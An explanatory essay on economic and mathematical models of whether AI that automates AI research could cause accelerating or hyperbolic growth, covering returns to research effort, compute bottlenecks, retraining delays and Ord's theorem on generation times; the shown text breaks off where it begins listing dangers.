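*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an essay by one of Roodman's colleagues, explains why growth since 1880 can't settle whether an explosion is coming. In the models the essayist finds most plausible, ideas become harder to find, so even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. These models don't predict faster growth after 1880, because higher output no longer led to more workers. If it did so again, the same models would allow growth faster than exponential. A century without acceleration is therefore weak evidence against an explosion driven by AI, and it isn't evidence for one either.

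Li, Gao and colleagues wrote in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a month before von Foerster's date, that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software. For such growth to occur, AI systems would have to do enough research in place of people to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The supply of chips and electricity would also have to keep up, or income would again stop producing more researchers.

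## Equations for AI that speeds up AI research

Whether automated research can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas depends on two exponents in an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

In Jones's work, A is the level of technology in the whole economy and L is the number of researchers. The other letters stand for fixed numbers:

- **δ** is the productivity of a single researcher.
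- **λ** measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast.
- **β** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". If β were 0, a constant number of researchers would raise A by a constant percentage each year. If β is 1, they add only a constant amount each year.

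The percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β. If β is above 0 and the number of researchers L is constant, this rate falls as A rises, so A grows more slowly than any exponential. A grows exponentially only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, in which case each doubling of L brings λ/β doublings of A. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, r = λ/β.

The ratio can be well below 1. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the US economy. When it repeated the analysis, it got about 0.25. At 0.25, research effort has to rise 16-fold for each doubling of technology.

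### Replacing the researchers with software

Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that AI systems can do per unit of computing power. If AI does all the research on a stock of computing power C, the research workforce is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, this is the earlier equation dA/dt = cA^p with feedback exponent p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1, so the threshold for hyperbolic growth is r = 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the same derivation, except that Ord writes r for the exponent p.

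Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out (r = 0.63).

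But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Here r is 1.71. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling of the workforce takes fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

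In this model, a higher A means more copies of an AI researcher, with each copy no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound on an intelligence explosion, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But extra copies may be a poor substitute for ability. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

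Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also consider software progress that makes AI systems more capable instead of more numerous. In this case, A is training efficiency, which determines how capable a system developers can train with a given amount of computing power. To get the same equation, they have to assume that doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

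### Estimating r

The same ratio describes research by people, so it can be estimated before AI takes over the work. The usual method compares how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times research effort has doubled. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting published papers, and efficiency by using estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen.

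| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Epoch AI |

For reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, Ho and Whitfill's 90% range is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, because the developers of the open-source program Stockfish record how much each change improves it and how many tests they run. For the AI fields, the only figure for output is an average growth rate over several years. Epoch AI uses this average to narrow a broad range of plausible values for r, but cannot check whether the equation fits the ups and downs of progress, because an average doesn't show them.

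The counts of papers are also a rough measure of effort. Language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves that work out. If research in neighbouring fields grew more slowly, including it would raise r. Accounting for computing power could lower r, because researchers had more powerful computers every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may have depended on those computers.

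Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff. From 2022 to 2025, its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If computing power counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, r is about 0.96.

Eth and Davidson start from an estimate of r = 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it upwards. They think the improvements developers make to models after the main training run could as much as double r, and that new capabilities could double it again, so their best guess is 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would stay fixed in their scenario. These adjustments are judgements, not measurements, and they are larger than the gap between the computer vision estimate and the threshold.

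### Why λ came out above 1

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three AI fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They give no range for this average. The often-quoted range of 0.727 to 2.094 is for computer vision alone.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This contradicts Jones's assumption that researchers get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and explain that the data are too limited to estimate the two exponents separately.

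Under the equation, if research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates gives only λ/β, not λ or β separately. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits exactly as well as a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505. The method still estimates each exponent, but the estimates depend heavily on the range of values the researchers started with. Ho and Whitfill still hope that the ratio is reasonably accurate.

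Whether growth is explosive depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but how fast it explodes depends on the difference λ − β, which is much less certain.

### Nine doublings in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use these exponents to calculate how quickly progress could speed up once AI does all the research. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

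| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 |

After nine doublings, software is 512 times as efficient and its growth rate is a little over ten times what it was. A year of progress at the original pace then takes about five weeks. Li and colleagues calculate that, under the same equation, efficiency reaches infinity after 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

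The schedule changes considerably with a value of λ that Jones would accept. The next table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Growth rate is ten times higher after | A is infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months | 26 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months | 49 months |

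The uncertainty about r matters more. If β stays at 1.01 but r is 0.727, the bottom of the range for computer vision, the doublings get longer and nine of them take about eight years.

The starting point may be too cautious, however, because it assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, even though full automation would greatly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If AI systems were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, they could do the work of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency would by then be doubling every month or two. If the first doubling took one month, all nine would take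 less than four months.

Economists have tested Jones's equation mainly on economies that grow by a few percent a year. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so an unlimited workforce would produce unlimited progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

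### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

A model that fixes the amount of computing power leaves out feedback from better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, NBER Working Paper 35155) instead models a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

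Two sectors can produce explosive growth together even if neither could alone. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and the size of their workforce is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Each doubling of the workforce brings r₁ doublings of software efficiency and r₂ doublings of chip performance. The workforce therefore gains r₁ + r₂ doublings, and growth is explosive if that sum is above 1. If r is 0.6 in both sectors, growth from either one alone would slow down, but the sum is 1.2, so combined growth is explosive.

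Estimates for chips are much higher. Eth and Davidson cite a value of about 5 for the processors used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though they say it may be somewhat too high. It isn't directly comparable with the software estimates because it measures effort by research spending, which includes equipment as well as labour. If it is even roughly right, including hardware makes the threshold easy to pass. But companies need years to build factories and bring new chips into production, so this loop would run more slowly than the software loop.

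### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

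An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only becomes more capable, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow. Each kind of improvement has its own returns ratio, and the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

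The calculation for efficiency resembles the earlier estimates of r. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper and finds a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year, which multiplies efficiency by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year. The number of staff at AI companies has grown at 0.86 a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives 1.07, barely above the threshold.

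Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human.

1. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days.
2. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.
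3. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.
4. With computing power fixed, the share of research that only people can do would therefore shrink by about 69% a year.

This gives a capability ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold. The result depends on the assumption that research tasks have a similar spread of lengths to METR's tests, which cover only 96 tasks.

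Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Efficiency passed the threshold in 56% of cases, capability in 85% and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

In Tadepalli's model, growth can be explosive even though AI never automates research completely, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. This counters the common objection that an explosion is impossible if some tasks always need people. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce explosive growth.

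The speed needed depends on whether extra work on the automated tasks can make up for limited work on the others. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks at no cost. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, output can rise only tenfold, because people can do ten times as much of each remaining task. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, to the degree Tadepalli considers most likely, output can rise about 370-fold. In both cases, output can't rise further until AI takes over more tasks.

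### Scarce computing power

Neither the 17-month schedule nor Tadepalli's model includes the computing power needed for experiments. Researchers have to test a new training method before they know whether it works, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of computers would soon have to wait to run their tests.

The importance of this bottleneck depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing power, a company uses σ percent more labour per unit of computing power. At σ = 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, either can largely replace the other.

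A standard formula for research input is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where K is computing power for experiments, L is labour and both equal 1 today. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Research input then approaches 2^(−1/ρ), however many researchers there are.

| σ | ρ | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
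| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the objection with the value in the first row. With that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. A year of progress would then take twelve days, but growth could not keep accelerating. Models of AI and economic growth often put σ between 0.5 and 0.67 for substitution between tasks. If the same values applied to experiments, the maximum speedup would be much smaller.

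Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, computing power and labour are substitutes. They are strong complements in the other version, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The value of σ therefore remains uncertain until someone establishes how large experiments need to be.

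At σ = 1, between these cases, there is no absolute limit, but adding only labour has less effect. Ho and Whitfill estimate, based on how OpenAI divides its spending, that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input. If only labour grows, r must be multiplied by the remaining third. Their estimate of r for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and Chan and colleagues' average from 1.39 to 0.46, both far below the threshold.

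Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment on such models. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Small experiments can be informative about large models. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

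Not every discovery carries over so well. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. A study that Tadepalli cites retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of the models' size. If only size-independent gains were available on a fixed stock of computers, the efficiency ratio would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07. This is an extreme case, since today's computers are already large enough to benefit from many size-dependent improvements.

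Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an AI system can test whether a change makes training faster. Biology has less of it, because its experiments are slow and expensive.

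### Harder ideas and distant limits

*Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* condenses a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim with little evidence. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

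Jones's equation already includes this effect in β. A commenter on the summary similarly replies that progress can speed up even if each improvement is harder than the last, provided the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above 0, but only a β at least as large as λ rules out an explosion. Thorstad's examples still make it risky to assume that r is above 1, since r is far below 1 for the economy as a whole.

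He also argues, more damagingly for the model, that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather prediction. The number of transistors on a chip rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This argument weakens the version of the model in which A measures training efficiency and AI systems become more capable, but not the version in which efficiency simply produces more copies of an AI that is already good enough.

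If the effective number of researchers grows only as A^c, with c below 1, the feedback exponent is 1 + cλ − β. With Chan and colleagues' figures, growth is explosive only if c is above 0.72, so each doubling of training efficiency must increase the effective number of researchers by at least 65%. Nobody has measured c well. It could be above 1 if one brilliant researcher can achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot.

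Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there, because at the limit of what software can do on a given computer, more research brings no improvement and r is zero. AI researchers have already used some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has automated AI research. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation amount to less than three orders of magnitude. If the Forethought range is right, the limit is too far away to prevent a tenfold acceleration. But r could fall below 1 long before software reaches the limit, and the historical estimates, which are averages over past years, don't show how quickly r is falling.

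### What AI companies report about their own research

AI already does a large part of the work of AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Li and colleagues report that at OpenAI in mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked.

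These figures don't determine r, because they measure how much work AI does, not how much the software improves as a result. An agent may run all day on a task that a researcher would have finished in an hour, or on one that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Suppose AI does 26% of the research at each of two companies. If doubling research effort makes software 2.6 times as efficient at the first and 1.6 times as efficient at the second, r is about 1.4 at the first and 0.7 at the second. With full automation and no bottlenecks, progress would accelerate at the first and slow down at the second.

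Output figures alone wouldn't be enough either, since the companies have also been adding computing power. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data on automation may not resolve the disagreement, because experts make different assumptions about how AI research works. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, randomly giving researchers computing budgets of different sizes. If those with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as those with large ones, scarce computing power would be a much weaker objection.

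## Delays and the time each round of improvement takes

An equation such as dA/dt = cA^p assumes that every gain in A speeds up further research immediately. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Developers design a model, train it for weeks or months, test it and deploy it before it can help develop the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, which also grow one generation at a time.

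In some feedback loops the rounds are too short to matter. In Ord's example, a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The volume steps up about every tenth of a second, and listeners often can't hear the separate steps, so a continuous equation describes the rise well enough. A round of AI research, by contrast, can take months or years.

### Rounds of equal length

Let A_n be the ability of an AI system after n rounds, by whatever measure, and let f(A_n) be the gain from the next round. Then

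A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If every round takes the same time, A can't reach infinity at a finite date, however steeply f rises. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

The next table applies this to the hyperbola with p = 2 that starts at 1, initially grows at 2% a year and reaches infinity at year 50. In the last column, the gains arrive once a year instead of continuously.

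| Year | Continuous feedback | One round a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 49 | 50 | 14 |
| 50 | Infinite | 18 |
| 53 | – | 64 |
| 55 | – | 575 |
| 57 | – | 1 million |
| 58 | – | 20 billion |

A no longer becomes infinite, but the surge comes only a few years after t*. With monthly rounds, A passes a trillion trillion by year 51. So t* can remain a good forecast of the surge as long as the rounds are short compared with the time A takes to double at the start.

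Once the surge begins, the number of digits in A roughly doubles every round, which is double-exponential growth. Growth is even faster under a rule that adds e^A each round. If A starts at 1, it goes to 3.7, then 45, then about 3 × 10^19, and then to a number with more than 10^19 digits. Mathematicians call this tetrational growth, because A grows like a tower of powers that gets one storey taller each round, but A is still finite at every date.

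Ord warns against confusing the generation time with the doubling time. A one-second round that doubles A and a two-second round that quadruples it have different generation times but the same doubling time. In the yearly column above, the generation time stays at one year, but the average doubling time shrinks towards zero because each round contains about twice as many doublings as the one before.

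If each round of improvement takes the same amount of time, even tetrational growth stays finite at every finite date. This also weakens the critique's claim that a curve without a damping term must diverge.

### Ord's theorem

The rounds can also vary in length. As with the doublings in the continuous models, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time if each is half as long as the one before, but not if their lengths shrink only as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

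Ord's theorem, from August 2026, applies to any quantity that improves in rounds. It reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite gain, so A is still finite on that date. If the second fails, A never passes some finite level. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some finite date, and their gains take A past every level before that date.

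Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. A process that fails one condition can't make up for it by doing extremely well on the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the figures below, A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year.

In the first example, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A goes from 1 to 2, to 8, to 2,048 and then to a number with 620 digits in just over two years. Its growth is tetrational, but the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, so A is finite at every date.

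In the second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The rounds take about 100.6 years in total and their gains add up to infinity, so A becomes infinite in the 101st year. But A takes about 64 years to gain 100, and its total gain reaches 1,000 only in the last two days before it becomes infinite.

The example without a singularity is therefore the explosive one, at least until just before the other reaches its singularity. The rounds also take almost the same time in both examples. Even at the hundredth round, their lengths differ by less than 5%, which is too little for any realistic measurement of AI research to detect. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a very poor guide to how fast it progresses over any period of practical interest.

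The size of the gains matters so little to the theorem that even severe diminishing returns don't prevent a singularity. In an earlier toy model of such returns by the computer scientist Aaron Roth, an AI adds to a stock of research at a pace equal to its intelligence, and its intelligence is some function of that stock. If intelligence is proportional to the stock, it doubles at every step and has more than 300 digits after 1,000 steps. If intelligence is the square root of the stock, it rises only in a straight line. If intelligence is the logarithm of the stock, it is still below 17 after a million steps.

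Roth concluded that an exponential intelligence explosion requires research without diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. He accepted one objection, that each breakthrough might raise ability by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, which makes proportional returns more plausible. His argument for slow growth also depends on every round of improvement taking the same time. If the first round took one year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. Intelligence would be infinite by then even in the logarithmic case, because it still grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

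### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

Ord's main example of rounds that shrink fast enough is a simplified version of a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Each round doubles the speed of computers. Suppose AI takes over the research and the first round takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next round takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The rounds add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years. Speed doubles in every round, so it grows without limit and becomes infinite at year 4.

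A singularity doesn't require computers to improve exponentially. As Ord recounts, Moravec found that it is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. The tenth generation would then finish its round in a hundredth of the time the first took, and all the infinitely many rounds together would take about 1.64 times as long as the first. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds shrink as 1/n, so their total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

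Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reached infinity by a different route, with more AI researchers instead of faster ones. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every four years, and that it would double in two once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = kc.

Here c is the size of the whole research community, x is computing power per dollar, R is the rate of spending on AI researchers, and both c and x start at 1. A larger research community lowers the price of computing faster, and at lower prices the same spending adds more AI researchers. Solomonoff combined the equations and found that dc/dt contains a term in c², so c follows much the same path as the hyperbola with p = 2.

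How soon c becomes infinite depends on spending. At R = 1, a year's budget at the starting price buys as much capacity as the entire human community has, and c becomes infinite in under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes more than 21. Solomonoff thought the 11-year case could begin about forty years after he wrote, when machines equivalent to 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million and people might spend $10 million a year on them.

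He predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years, not an infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought one weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had required radically new technologies in the past. The equations also have no delay, so a machine starts contributing the moment someone pays for it. Any fixed delay between a purchase and its effect on research would remove the infinity.

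### A fixed deployment lag

Li and colleagues proved a similar result in October 2026 for Jones's equation with fully automated research. A is again the efficiency of AI software. They assume that an improvement helps the automated workforce only after a deployment lag D, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current level of A:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ.

If the lag D is zero and the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time. Any fixed positive lag, even one day, prevents this, however large r is.

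The proof starts by writing B for A^β, which turns the equation into

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r,

where C is a fixed number. During the first stretch of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from before the start. Those are finite, so B rises at a finite speed and is finite at the end of the stretch. The next stretch depends only on the values from the first, and the argument repeats indefinitely.

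If r is above 1, the same equation implies double-exponential growth in the long run. B is roughly raised to the power r during each lag, which multiplies its logarithm, and that of A, by r. As a result, log A eventually doubles every D × log 2/log r. With a lag of three months and r = 1.386, that is about every 6.4 months. If A were a thousand in this phase, it would be about a million 6.4 months later and a trillion after another 6.4 months. With r = 1.07, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range for language models, log A would take about 31 months to double.

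The lag also slows early growth considerably. Suppose A initially grows at a rate of 15.4% a month, which would double it in 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. With the exponents Chan and colleagues use and no lag, A grows 512-fold in 15 months and becomes infinite before month 17. In a numerical solution with a three-month lag, the same increase takes about 31 months, and A passes a million times its starting level during the fourth year.

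Delays in Hutchinson's equation make a population overshoot its limit and fall back. Here the delay is in the feedback that drives growth, and A has no such limit, so it only rises.

The proof assumes that the lag never shrinks and that all the feedback passes through it. Li and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover systems with an additional instantaneous channel. If even 1% of the automated workforce could use each improvement immediately, that 1% would follow the original equation with a smaller constant, and the infinity would return. Even the fastest real channel takes some time, though, so this exception matters less than it seems to.

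They also prove that a fixed lag prevents an explosion in a version where ideas of a fixed size arrive at random, but whether growth is still double-exponential in that version remains open. Neither version includes a ceiling on A or a shortage of computing power, so the growth predicted with a lag is no more reliable as a forecast than the explosion predicted without one.

### How short can a round get?

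The generation time depends on what AI systems are improving. In Ord's examples, it is seconds for better scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and check its work), months for better training methods, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the expected lags are likewise shortest in software and longest in chip production.

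Ord doubts that the fastest loops, in which a round takes seconds, could sustain an explosion alone. An AI agent could redesign its own scaffold over and over, but the model inside would stay the same, and the improvements would probably soon run out. Sustained progress would also need slower kinds of improvement. Ord expects AI to shorten many of these rounds considerably, but thinks each has some minimum time.

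What happens at that minimum depends on the gain per round. If each round adds a fixed amount, A ends up rising in a straight line. If each round multiplies A by the same factor, A ends up growing exponentially. Ord finds the second case quite plausible and describes the sequence it would produce:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and A doubles at a steady pace.
2. **Super-exponential transition.** AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter, and the growth rate climbs.
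3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The rounds have reached their minimum length, and A again doubles at a steady pace, now much faster.
4. **Plateau.** A approaches a ceiling, and the curve turns out to be the upper part of an S.

Solomonoff's rounds can illustrate the second and third phases. Suppose building and installing the new computers takes half a year of each round, however fast the researchers become. The remaining time, a year and a half in the first round, still halves with each round. The rounds then last 2, 1.25, 0.875, 0.69 years and so on, approaching half a year.

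| Round | Speed of computers afterwards | End of round if all of it speeds up | End of round with a fixed half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | Year 3 | Year 3.25 |
| 3 | 8 times | Year 3.5 | Year 4.1 |
| 5 | 32 times | Year 3.9 | Year 5.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | Year 3.996 | Year 8 |
| 20 | 1 million times | Year 3.999996 | Year 13 |

At the original pace of one doubling every two years, the millionfold improvement would take 40 years. The fixed half-year removes the singularity at year 4, but growth still becomes four times as fast as the original pace. Doubling times fall steadily during the first few rounds, so a forecaster could easily extrapolate them to a singularity that does not occur.

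Ord thinks a hyperbolic model could still be useful during the transition. If each round is 10% shorter than the one before, the lengths of infinitely many rounds add up to ten times the length of the first. If rounds took six months and then began to shrink at this rate, the model would reach infinity after five years. It might predict growth well until the rounds stopped shrinking, and poorly after that.

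The third phase is exponential only if every round multiplies A by the same factor. In the model with a fixed lag, this factor keeps rising when r is above 1, so growth stays super-exponential even though the lag never gets shorter. A minimum generation time therefore prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time, but the steady doublings in Ord's sequence also require the factor to be constant. Ord acknowledges that other patterns of gains are possible.

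### Retraining and the disagreement over speed

Ord's theorem is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because the term usually means very fast progress, not infinite progress. The practical disagreement is over how much the length of each round slows progress. The most direct treatment is Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which predates Ord's paper. It examines the objection that developers take months to train each new model from scratch.

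The note concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. In a spreadsheet model, Forethought compared explosions with and without retraining:

| Length of the initial training run | Time the explosion takes compared with no retraining | Duration, unless the inputs are very extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | About 3 times as long | More than 10 months |
| 30 days | About twice as long | More than 7 months |

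A simpler theoretical analysis in the same note gives a smaller slowdown. It assumes that training runs gradually get shorter as the explosion approaches, so they are already very short when the spreadsheet begins. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on how much developers can shorten training before the explosion starts. In a paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson also consider the months that training takes as a bottleneck and find possible workarounds.

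Ord discusses Eth and Davidson's case of AI systems that repeatedly speed up their own training. If the speed-ups continued indefinitely and were large enough, the rounds would satisfy the Zeno condition and produce a singularity. But Eth and Davidson don't claim the speed-ups could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. Both sides can be right, because progress can keep accelerating despite retraining, as Forethought argues, without ever reaching infinity, as Ord expects.

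Ord is also more doubtful than Forethought about the acceleration. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded a month before his paper appeared, he says that AI self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. Besides writing code, research involves choosing experiments and inventing new architectures, and he thinks current systems haven't demonstrated these strategic abilities. These doubts are about what AI can contribute to a round, and the theorem isn't evidence for or against them.

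### Danger without an infinity

A finite growth rate can still be too fast for society to manage. In Ord's example, AI simply makes research ten times as fast. If human researchers would have followed the path A(t), progress now follows A(10t), and each year brings progress that would have taken a decade. The curve keeps its shape, so an exponential stays exponential, with a doubling time one tenth as long.

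In the interview, Ord describes four dangers that would follow even from a temporary speed-up:

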